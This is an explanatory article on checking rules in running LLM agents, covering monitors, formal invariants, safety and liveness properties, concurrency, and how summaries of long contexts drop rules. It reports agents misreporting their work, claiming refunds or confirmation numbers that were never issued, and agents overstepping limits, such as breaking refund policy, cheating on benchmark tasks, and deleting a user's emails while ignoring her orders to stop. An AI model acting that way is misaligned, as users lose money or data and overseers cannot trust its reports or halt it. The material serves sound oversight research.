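# Invariant checking in running LLM agents and the limits of self-checking

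## Agents, steps and invariants

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) act as well as write. The model outputs a request, such as a database lookup, a refund or a change to a file, and ordinary software carries it out. One task may take dozens of these actions, and a condition that must hold through all of them is called an invariant. For example, a shop's agent must never reveal a customer's order to a stranger. Invariant checking compares each step, during the run, with an exact statement of what must hold (the specification). Either fixed code or a language model can do the comparing, and the model is often the same one that chose the action.

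### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the context, a single text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with. The tool call is only a request until the harness executes it. The harness then appends the call and its result to the context and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user.

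Codex sends the whole conversation with every query, so the model's only information about the run is what that text contains. Hundreds of tool calls can bring the text to its maximum length, and the harness then replaces the older parts with a summary (compaction).

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop as five formal transitions. Infer produces the model's output, Invoke extracts a tool call from it, Execute runs the tool, Feedback appends the result to the model's input, and Terminate ends the run when the output contains no tool call. Only Execute changes anything outside the model's text, so after Invoke the harness has the exact tool call before it has had any effect.

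A trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls with their arguments, and results. Kamath and colleagues leave messages out of their traces and add to each tool call selected facts about the database from just before the tool ran. A step here is one pass of the loop. A message to the customer counts as an action, as a refund does, because it can reveal the details of an order.

### The world and the context

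The harness keeps the context, but the orders and payments are stored elsewhere, and the two can disagree. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this separation. A language model plays a customer, and an agent serves that customer with tools for a shop's or an airline's database. The shop has 500 users and 1,000 orders. The agent sees only the parts of the database that its tools return. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) classes the set-up as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the actor must choose actions based on observations, without seeing the true state.

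An excerpt in the agent's context can become outdated. Suppose a customer paid $120 for an $80 lamp and a $40 kettle. The agent checks the order and finds no refunds. While the customer looks for a photo of the broken lamp, a clerk refunds the $80. The agent's context still shows no refunds, so a full refund of $120 appears valid, but it would bring the total refunded to $200.

What the model adds to the context can also be wrong from the start. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, compared what agents told customers in τ-bench runs with what the agents had retrieved and done. After a customer agreed to an action, GPT-5 repeatedly said it would carry it out and then issued no tool call. Mistral-Large-3 reported the retrieved data faithfully in only 45% of airline runs; in others it made up prices, flight details or confirmation numbers. *From Confident Closing to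 Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for runs in which the agent claims to have succeeded but failed. A check that reads only the context inherits these errors, so a check on whether the $120 refund is safe has to query the database.

### Invariants in program proof

The idea of an invariant comes from proofs about ordinary programs. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) attached a proposition to every connection between the commands of a flowchart. If control enters a command when the incoming proposition is true, the outgoing proposition must be true if control leaves. By induction on the number of commands executed, if the proposition at the start of the program is true, each later proposition is true when control reaches it.

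In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, adapted the method to program text. He wrote $P\{Q\}R$ for "if $P$ is true before program $Q$ starts, $R$ is true when $Q$ completes", and gave this rule for a loop that repeats $S$ as long as $B$ is true:

$$\text{if } P \wedge B\,\{S\}\,P \quad \text{then} \quad P\,\{\text{while } B \text{ do } S\}\,\neg B \wedge P$$

If $P$ is true at the start and each pass leaves it true, it is true after any number of passes, including none. Hoare's example uses repeated subtraction to divide $x$ by $y$. The program sets a remainder $r$ to $x$ and a quotient $q$ to 0. While $y \le r$, it subtracts $y$ from $r$ and adds 1 to $q$. Every pass preserves the property $x = r + y \times q$. With $x = 17$ and $y = 5$, the pair $(r, q)$ runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and $r + y \times q$ equals 17 each time. Hoare does not use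 the word "invariant" in stating the rule, but later teaching texts do, such as Ardis's *Invariant Assertions for Program Proofs* (2005).

The equation is briefly false during a single pass. When $r$ has dropped to 12 and $q$ is still 0, the right-hand side is 12. We therefore have to state the unit of progress after which an invariant must hold. For an agent that unit is the step, so an invariant of an agent run is a property that holds at the start and must still hold after every step.

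The definition of an invariant carries over to agents better than Hoare's method of proof does. Hoare could prove from the text of the loop body, without running it, that every pass preserves the equation. An agent's loop body calls a language model, and nobody can deduce the model's next output from the program text. Preserving the property therefore requires either reasoning about the tools' code, as with any ordinary program, or checking each step as it happens.

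### Four rules for a customer-service agent

The running example is an agent for an online shop. It has tools that identify a customer, look up an order and issue a refund, and it works under four rules:

- **R1.** No order details before the agent has confirmed the customer's identity.
- **R2.** Refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid for it.
- **R3.** Refunds go only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.
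- **R4.** The agent does only what the customer asked.

R1 and R3 closely follow the retail policy in τ-bench. R4 is similar to that policy's requirement that the agent list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. R2 has no direct counterpart in the policy, but few shops would dispute it.

R2 is the easiest to write down exactly. For every order, refunded ≤ paid. At the start of the run that is $0 ≤ $120, and a refund of amount $a$ preserves it if refunded + $a$ ≤ paid. (Had an earlier run already refunded too much, the property would be false at the start, and no care in later steps would make it an invariant.)

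For R1, Kamath and colleagues require that the trace contain a successful call identifying a user before any order lookup, and that the order exist and belong to that user. Their version of R3 accepts a refund if the payment method matches the one on record for the order or if its identifier contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the gift card is an existing one, so something else has to, such as the check inside τ-bench's tools that rejects a payment method missing from the customer's profile. R4 is harder to check than the others because no field in the database records what the customer wanted. The evidence is in the conversation, which a person or a program has to interpret.

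### Goals, success tests, preconditions and prompts

A goal, such as the customer having been refunded $80 for the lamp, is typically false at the start, and the agent is supposed to make it true. Keeping an invariant doesn't ensure that this happens. An agent that turned every customer away would keep all four rules. Hoare's loop rule has the same limit, since it doesn't show whether the loop ever finishes.

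A test of the final state also doesn't establish that an invariant held throughout the run. τ-bench scores a run by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome and checking the agent's messages for required information. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can violate the policy by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation and still get full marks. Cao and colleagues found that, across three models, 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench scored as successes contained at least one violation. When they counted only successes without violations, GPT-5's score on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%. The violations they counted include misquoting the policy and leaving a question unanswered, so not all of them are forbidden actions. They also used GPT-5 to identify the violations. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline runs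 it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but this review doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

A precondition, the $P$ in Hoare's $P\{Q\}R$, has to be true once, before $Q$ begins. "Identify the customer at the start of the conversation" is a precondition. Suppose the customer identifies herself and then, ten messages later, gives the number of a friend's order. The precondition was met, but R1 in Kamath and colleagues' version forbids the lookup because the order belongs to somebody else.

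An invariant and an instruction in a prompt are easy to confuse because their wording can be identical. An instruction is text in the context that influences what the model does but doesn't determine it. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer who had paid by credit card wanted the refund sent to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund even though R3 was in its prompt. Good behaviour is also weak evidence that the instruction caused it. When Yao and colleagues deleted the entire policy from the prompt of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, its success on retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, presumably because shop rules are mostly common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

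### Where a check can stand

Before an action, the harness has a tool call that it has not yet run. If a check blocks the call at this point, nothing has happened, and for a payment that cannot be recalled, this is the only point at which a check can prevent the loss. Because there is no result yet, the check must rely on the arguments and the current state. These are enough for R2, which depends only on the amount and the refund ledger, but not for a search whose results might include another customer's orders.

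A check that runs after an action can use the result, but what it can still prevent depends on the action. If the agent has looked up an order too early, the details are in its context but have not reached the customer, so a check can still hold back the next message. Under the τ-bench policy, a refund for a cancelled order reaches a gift card immediately and other payment methods in five to seven business days. A shop that can stop pending transfers would therefore have days to catch a wrong refund to those other methods, but no time if it went to a gift card.

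*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a program that receives an event at each tool call and compares the sequence of events with an expected pattern. The program raised no alerts in ten runs of a three-agent demonstration with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a small Llama 3.2 model in two of the agents, it sometimes caught tool calls in the wrong order. An alert does not block anything by itself, so the harness or a person has to act on it.

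A check at the end of a run can use the whole trace, so it can detect missing actions that no single step reveals, such as a refund that the agent promised but never issued. Kamath and colleagues therefore check once more before a run may close, and mark the run as an error if a required call is still outstanding. A check at this point can require the missing call, correct a record or alert a person, but it is too late to prevent a wrong refund issued at step six.

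### Who checks, and how to count the errors

A monitor is a program outside the model that uses fixed rules to check proposed or completed steps against a specification. For R2, the refund comparison takes a few lines of code. In a self-check, the model that acted, or another instance of it, judges the action. A reviewer agent is a separate call to the same or a different model that approves or blocks a proposed action. If the model is the same, the review is also a self-check. Using a separate call does not guarantee that the agent will follow the specification. Kamath and colleagues ran a τ-bench task with DynaGuard, a language model that judges an agent's output against a written policy, and the agent still looked up a customer's order without identifying her and told her the details, in breach of R1.

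Any such check can fail in two directions. Take 1,000 proposed refunds, of which 20 break a rule:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Acceptable refunds | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The false negative rate is the share of real violations that the check lets through, here 5 of 20, or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks, 49 of 980, or 5%. A third measure is the share of blocks that were mistaken, 49 of 64, or about 77%, which is this high only because violations are rare. Published "false positive" figures can refer to this third measure. The 4.8% to 6.2% that Cao and colleagues report for their judge, for example, is a share of the runs it flagged rather than of the acceptable runs. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a check that never blocked anything would be right in 98% of cases, while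 this one is right in 94.6%.

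## Which properties can be maintained during a run

### A refund limit needs memory

R2 caps the total refunds on an order at what the customer paid. A rule that only checks each refund against the price of the order can't enforce this. If a customer who paid $120 asks for $70 back and later for another $60, both refunds pass because each is below $120, but the shop has refunded $130.

The step rule fails because it ignores earlier refunds. Write $r$ for the total refunded so far, $p$ for the amount paid and $a$ for the proposed refund. The total after the refund is $r + a$, so R2 survives the step exactly when

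$$r + a \le p.$$

The check allows the first refund because 0 + 70 ≤ 120. It blocks the second because 70 + 60 = 130 > 120, though it would still allow a refund of up to $50. The check never blocks a refund that R2 permits, but it needs the running total, which is not in the tool call.

An invariant is inductive if, as in Hoare's loop rule, every permitted step that starts with it true also ends with it true. A proof then has to consider only the state just before each step. R2 is inductive if the check reads $r$ from the shop's ledger. It is not inductive if the harness keeps its own total $m$ of the refunds it has executed and tests $m + a \le p$. For example, when $m = 0$ and $r = 100$, R2 holds because 100 ≤ 120, but the test allows a $50 refund because 0 + 50 ≤ 120, and this brings the actual total to $150.

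To repair the proof, we have to strengthen the property to "$m = r$ and $r \le p$". A refund through the harness adds $a$ to both $m$ and $r$, so the stronger property still holds. A refund by a clerk adds only to $r$, so the property fails. Assuming $m = r$ therefore means assuming that everyone in the shop who can issue refunds does so through the harness, which is easy to overlook until someone writes out the proof.

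### Two sub-agents and one total

Even the correct test fails if two sub-agents run it at once. Both read $r = 0$, so one's $70 payment passes (0 + 70 ≤ 120) and so does the other's $60 payment (0 + 60 ≤ 120). Both pay, and the total is $130 again. The ledger may also be wrong, because of what database engineers call a lost update. If each sub-agent writes back the total it computed, the second write replaces 70 with 60, and the ledger shows $60 when $130 was paid.

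The problem is old, but agents leave much more time for it to happen. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) models an agent's operation as a read, a generation phase and a write. Generation takes seconds to minutes, during which other agents can change the data. Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, and in a pilot with real models found agents acting on outdated data in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workload. The 1% and 100% workloads were built to give extreme results, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is in deployed systems. The problem also isn't confined to totals. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists races, deadlocks, missed handshakes and premature termination among the hazards for LLM agents that share resources.

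One remedy is locking, which stops others from changing the data between an agent's read and its write. Another lets the agent work from a snapshot and rejects its write if the data it read have since changed. Without this check, the snapshot doesn't help, because both sub-agents would have a consistent copy of the old total. In Khan's measurements, locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snapshots with the check used about 8% more tokens on one workload and had no clear overhead on the others.

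R2 allows an even simpler method. The comparison needs only the amount from the model, so after the model has finished generating, the payment tool can read $r$, test it, pay and record the new total as one indivisible operation. Whichever refund comes second is then checked against the updated total and fails.

### Seven types of rule

How much a check has to know varies with the rule. The table lists seven types, using the shop's four rules where they fit.

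| Type | Example | What the check must observe | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | No gift card has a negative balance | The current record | Code |
| Precondition | A refund goes to the original payment method or an existing gift card (R3) | The call's arguments and the customer's record just before the call | Code |
| Order of actions | No order details before identification (R1) | Earlier calls and their results | Code |
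| Budget | Refunds never exceed the amount paid (R2) | A running total that includes everybody's refunds | Code, if test and payment are one operation |
| Information flow | Nothing in one customer's file affects what the agent tells another | Several runs that differ only in that file | Nobody, from a single run; code can enforce a stricter substitute |
| Scope | The agent touches only the orders in its current case | The call's arguments and a list of the orders in the case | Code, once a person has drawn up the list |
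| User intent | The agent does only what the customer asked (R4) | The conversation and what the customer meant by it | The customer; other people and models can only estimate it |

The harness can turn many of these into rules about a single state by storing a little extra information. For example, if it stores the identified customer in a variable, R1 requires only that each order the agent looks up belong to that customer.

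*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives similar rules for commercial agents, such as not shipping a product before payment is confirmed, or not exceeding an account's daily limit. It expresses them in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of steps. In LTL, $\Box\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every step, $\Diamond\varphi$ that it holds at some step, and $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$ that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ becomes true. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy, 2026) applies this kind of logic to traces of tool calls.

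R1 can be written as $\Box(\text{lookup} \to \text{identified})$, where "identified" refers to the stored variable. It is easy to write $\neg\text{lookup}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{identified}$ ("no lookup until the customer is identified") instead, but the operator $\mathcal{U}$ also requires that the identification eventually happens. If a customer only asks about opening hours and never identifies herself, the run violates this second formula although the agent did nothing wrong.

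### Safety and liveness

The faulty formula combines a ban on something with a requirement that something else happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact definitions of the two. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$, in which a run that ends repeats its last state forever, and a property as a set $P$ of such sequences. Let $\sigma_i$ be the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. $P$ is a safety property if

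$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\beta$ ranges over all continuations. Every violation thus happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo it. R2 is a safety property. Once the shop has refunded $130, no continuation makes this a run in which the total never exceeded $120. (Recovering the $10 would repair the accounts, but the total would still have been too high for a while.)

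$P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ can still turn out well:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"Every complaint is eventually answered" is a liveness property, since the missing answers can always come later.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the faulty version of R1, the safety part is that no lookup comes before identification, and the liveness part is that identification eventually happens. To prove safety, one shows that each step preserves an invariant, as with the refund total. To prove liveness, one typically shows that some quantity, such as the number of steps left to the goal, keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Liveness is hard to prove for an LLM agent because nothing guarantees that the next model call brings the run closer to its goal.

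### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by observing a program's steps and terminating it before a step that would break the policy. The monitor has no information about the program's future or its other possible runs.

His argument has three steps. First, the monitor judges each run by itself, so the policy must be a condition on individual runs. Second, the run may end at any moment, so the monitor must reject a bad beginning and all its continuations, even if later steps could repair it. Third, the monitor can only reject a run after finitely many steps, so every violation must show in a finite trace. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, and no such monitor exists for any other policy. R1 meets these conditions, as it is one of the history-based access-control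 rules that Basin (2012) gives as examples of enforceable policies.

Schneider describes these monitors as automata. The automaton's state holds what the monitor must remember, and the monitor terminates the program if it attempts a step for which the current state has no transition. His first example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, needs two states. A basic version of R1 also needs two. The initial state has no transition for an order lookup, and a successful identification leads to a state that has one. For R2, the state is a running total. A running sum can in principle require unlimited storage, but Schneider expected practical policies to need little, and the shop needs one number per order.

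A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties by halting the program. It can enforce a deadline of 100 steps, because a halted program takes no more steps, but not a deadline of 100 seconds, because time keeps passing after the halt. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Halting the agent in the hallway after nine minutes would leave the stove on. The paper's monitor therefore uses earlier runs to estimate how likely the current run is to stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

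The theory also assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the program cannot alter the monitor's memory. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the policy's definition of "send" must include them all. If the shop's agent has a general database tool that can also write refunds, checking only the refund tool doesn't enforce R2.

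Monitors can be combined, so running one for each of R1, R2 and R3 enforces all three rules. A monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, but produces more false positives.

### What edit automata add

A monitor may be able to do more than stop the run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert their own. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while reporting to the program that they succeeded, then execute them once the series is complete and legal.

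Suppose the shop requires an accounting entry for every refund. The trace breaks this rule immediately after a refund, and the entry repairs it, so the rule isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the run would have to block every refund, because the run might end before the agent makes the entry. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the agent requests the entry and then execute both.

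Ligatti and colleagues require that the monitor's output always obey the policy and that the monitor leave runs that already obey it unchanged. They proved that edit automata can meet these requirements for every "renewal property", provided the empty trace is valid and a program can decide whether any finite trace is valid. A property is a renewal property if an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. Rules about transactions fit this definition, since the trace becomes valid again whenever a transaction is complete.

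Pretending to an LLM agent that an action has succeeded has side effects, because the model may tell the customer that her money is on its way while the harness still holds the refund. The harness can't hold that message in the same way if the agent needs her reply to continue. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the response and then decide not to send it.

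### When every complaint needs an answer

A monitor that can only stop the run cannot enforce "every complaint is eventually answered." The agent has not definitely broken the rule at any point, and stopping it would only prevent the answer. In Schneider's commercial example, a seller who has received payment may take no action except delivering the service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. Guaranteed delivery is a separate property that is not a safety property.

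Edit automata help only if the agent handles one complaint at a time. Ligatti and colleagues examined the equivalent case of a program that must eventually close every resource it opens. Suppose the agent opens complaints 1 and 2, answers 1, opens 3, answers 2, opens 4, answers 3, and so on. Every complaint gets answered, but one is always outstanding. The only valid beginning of the run is therefore the empty one, so the monitor would hold back all the agent's actions forever.

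When there is only one complaint at a time, the rule is enforceable in the formal sense, but that doesn't guarantee the customer an answer. If the agent opens a complaint and never answers it, the monitor doesn't execute the opening, so the resulting trace contains no unanswered complaint.

A shop can replace the rule with a safety property. It might require an answer within 20 steps, or forbid the agent from closing a run while a complaint is open, which is similar to the final check that Kamath and colleagues use. A monitor can detect a violation of either property from a finite trace. But if the monitor halts the agent at step 19, the complaint is still unanswered, and an agent that may not close its run can keep failing until the money for model calls runs out. To guarantee an answer, the shop needs somebody outside the run to take over the complaint.

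### Properties that compare several runs

Information-flow policies fail Schneider's condition that a policy must judge each run on its own. Suppose an agent has the files of two customers, Ana and Ben, in its context, and Ben asks for a discount and gets 10%. Whether Ana's file influenced the offer depends on what the agent would have offered if her file had been different, and the trace of this run doesn't contain that information.

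The strict form of the requirement is noninterference: what users with a high clearance do must have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, state it, for deterministic systems, as a condition on the set $T$ of all runs a system can have:

$$\forall t \in T\;\exists t' \in T:\; \text{high inputs}(t') = \varnothing \;\wedge\; \text{low events}(t') = \text{low events}(t).$$

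For every run, there must be another without the high-clearance inputs in which the low-clearance users observe the same events. The system may therefore have run $t$ only if it also has such a run $t'$. Clarkson and Schneider call such conditions on whole sets of runs hyperproperties. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another example. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics for stating hyperproperties and the algorithms for checking and monitoring them. For an LLM agent, comparing two runs would seldom be enough to check such a condition, since the model may offer different discounts even when both files are the same. A tester would have to compare how often the model makes each offer over many runs.

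Blocking actions removes possible runs from a system. This never breaks a safety property, but it can break noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If we remove every run except those that output the secret, the remaining system always reveals it. Likewise, if a monitor blocks Ben's discount whenever Ana's file contains a fraud warning, Ben can learn about the warning from the refusal.

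A monitor can enforce a stricter rule about single runs. One such rule is the ban on sending after a file read, which also blocks messages unrelated to the file. For the shop, the monitor could bar a run that has loaded one customer's file from loading another's. This prevents information from passing between the files through the context, but not through memory that several runs share.

### What a monitor cannot observe

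A check on R1 can establish that the identification tool returned a match, but not that the person typing is the customer, because anyone who knows her email address and whatever else the tool requires will pass. Similarly, a photo of a broken lamp may show somebody else's lamp. A rule about tool calls and records covers such facts only as far as the records are accurate.

Records can also change while an agent is working, as they did when the clerk refunded the lamp. In Khan's hypothetical scenario, a booking agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and starts drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the 14th. No component has failed, and a monitor with only the booking agent's trace would find no error in any step. A check at the shared record would catch the change.

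Agents on different machines may not have a common order of events. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an agent, the Committer, that may merge a code change only if another agent, the TestRunner, has reported a pass and no later failure. (A security scan must also be clear, and both results must concern the same version of the change.) The TestRunner reports a pass, then finds and reports a failure, but the second message is still in transit when the Committer decides to merge. A monitor reading a log sorted by sending time would have blocked the merge, because the failure comes before it in that log, but the Committer could not have known about the failure.

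Causal Past Logic therefore states rules in terms of what the deciding agent could have known. An event is causally visible to an agent if it is one of the agent's own or if a chain of messages connects it to the agent's present state. The formula $@A(\varphi)$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the latest visible event of agent $A$. The rule on test results is

$$@\text{TestRunner}\big((\textit{status} \ne \text{failed} \wedge \textit{status} \ne \text{pending})\;\mathsf{S}\;\textit{status} = \text{passed}\big),$$

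where $\mathsf{S}$ stands for "since": there has been a pass, and since then the status has been neither "failed" nor "pending". In the example the formula is true, and the Committer merges.

To evaluate such formulas, each agent keeps a vector clock, which counts the events it knows about from each agent, along with the latest values of the relevant formulas and variables. Every message carries this information. The receiver copies only the entries for which the sender's count is higher, so a message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer information. Bollig proved that the value an agent computes this way always equals the value the logic defines for that event. The overhead is small with few agents. The code-review rule, with four participants, took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 KB to each message. In a scaling test with a different formula, the added data grew from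 1.1 KB with 2 agents to 17 KB with 32.

The theorem is about visible events, so it doesn't prevent the faulty merge. That may be tolerable when the team can revert a merge, but less so for a payment. Causal visibility also doesn't help with the two sub-agents' refunds. Neither sub-agent can see the other's refund, so each finds its rule satisfied, and the shop pays $130. Checking a budget requires one place, such as the ledger, where all the refunds arrive in a single order. R1 is easier to check from partial knowledge, because messages still in transit can't undo a successful identification earlier in the run.

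### What the customer asked for

R4 looks like the other rules when written in LTL: $\Box(\text{refund}(x) \to \text{asked}(x))$, "the agent refunds only what the customer asked it to refund". However, it is hard to determine whether "asked" is true. Alamdari and colleagues use a labelling function to turn the text of a run into true or false values for such terms, then apply fixed rules to those values. Their example of a term that is hard to recognize is "warmly greet". On rules about sequences of events, even small models that only supplied the labels did as well as or better than frontier models that judged the runs unaided. Checking R4, though, consists almost entirely of labelling whether the customer asked for the refund.

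If the customer writes, "The lamp arrived broken, can you sort this out?", she may want the $80 back or a new lamp. "Cancel it all" could refer to one order or to three. A predicate fixed in advance would have to list the wordings that count as a refund request, and any list would let through some unwanted refunds and block some that the customer plainly wanted.

The shop can substitute a rule that code can check, for example that the customer must press a confirmation button under a description of the refund. That is an order-of-actions rule, like R1. Pressing the button shows that she agreed to what was on the screen, which may differ from what she asked for if the description was misleading or she didn't read it. The rule also blocks a refund she has explicitly requested if she hasn't pressed the button.

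Translating an informal rule into an exact one is difficult even when an exact version exists. Bollig asked Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to write rules in Causal Past Logic from short prose descriptions. In one of three attempts at the harder task, the agent placed the "since" operator so that the rule referred to the wrong participant's history. The agent's own tests exposed the mistake, and the corrected rule gave the expected result for all 27 possible histories. Nobody can list the expected results for R4 in this way, because what counts as asking varies between conversations.

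## How an agent loses a rule it was following

If no code enforces a rule, the rule exists during a run only as text in the context. Suppose the shop's instructions contain R3, and early in a long conversation the agent follows it by refusing to send a refund to PayPal. A hundred messages later the customer asks again, and the agent agrees. Compaction may have deleted R3 from the context. R3 may still be there but have little influence on the model's output because so much other text now surrounds it. Or the model may break R3 to finish the task, for example if the customer's card has expired and she won't accept a gift card.

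A saved copy of the context shows whether the rule was missing. Lost influence and overriding are harder to tell apart, since the rule is present in both cases. If repeating the rule just before the request makes the agent comply, lost influence is the more likely explanation.

### Deletion by compaction

In *Governance Decay*, a single-author preprint from June, Chen (2026) measured what happens when compaction deletes a rule. Each test is a single session. An early message states a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A long series of harmless tasks follows, and then a request that the agent can't carry out without breaking the rule. The request includes all the necessary data, so the agent has no other reason to decline. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an outside address. Chen ran nine tasks on seven models under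 seven conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

No model broke the rule while it was in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the session contained no rule, the models took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so compaction removed roughly two-thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek took the forbidden action more often after compaction (59%) than with no rule (37%). Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden request look like ordinary pending work, but the difference could be chance because each figure comes from only 27 episodes.

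To test whether the missing rule was the cause, Chen had a language model judge whether each summary still contained it. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule (90 episodes) and 38% when it didn't (315 episodes). These figures come from five of the models and include episodes in which an attacker's text encouraged the summarizer to omit the rule. An experiment on GLM-5.1 provides stronger evidence because Chen edited the summary directly. GLM never broke the rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens (word fragments). It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without it, and the rate returned to 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

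Chen also varied which model wrote the summary and which one then acted. The table shows the violation rates on the five company-specific tasks, with 15 episodes per combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seemed safe in the main test because its own summaries usually kept the rule. It broke the rule in 53% of episodes when given a summary by DeepSeek or Claude. In the table, average violation rates range from 9% to 60% across summarizers and from 29% to 55% across agents, so the summarizer matters more, but the agent matters too. This is a weaker claim than Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent.

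Violations also depend on the harness settings and on where the rule is placed. As Chen cut the permitted length of the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main test used a tight limit, so its 30% is not an estimate for deployed agents. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness left intact, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found only one agent that checks its own summaries, Gemini CLI.

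### Which rules a summary omits

Five of Chen's nine tasks involve company rules that a model has no reason to follow unless told to, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four involve safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the company rules but only 6 for the safety norms. Models often follow the safety norms without being instructed to, so their compliance doesn't show that the summary kept the rule. R3 is like the company rules, because a PayPal refund doesn't look wrong to a model that hasn't read the shop's policy.

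Summaries also tend to keep the goal and lose the restrictions on how to reach it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents the long task of rebuilding a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. The harness's summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep the user's constraints, but the first summary still lacked 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule doesn't come back. Models differed widely, with summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacking 2.73 rules on average and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacking 0.51.

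In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues offer a plausible reason. An agent can work out from its own files what it is building, but an instruction to leave something alone often exists only in the conversation. Likewise, the shop's agent can look up the order again after a compaction, but not the customer's remark that she wants to keep the kettle.

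An agent can break a rule before losing it. In the program-rebuilding runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have started it. The researchers suggest that a model that is already cheating may be less likely to restate the ban in its summary.

### The inbox deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to go through her inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* identifies her as Meta's director of AI alignment. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

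Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Her post doesn't include the summary that would confirm this. A lost instruction would explain only how the deletions started. The screenshot shows the agent still issuing commands as she writes "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything". These messages were new, so either the harness did not pass them to the model in time or the model carried on despite them.

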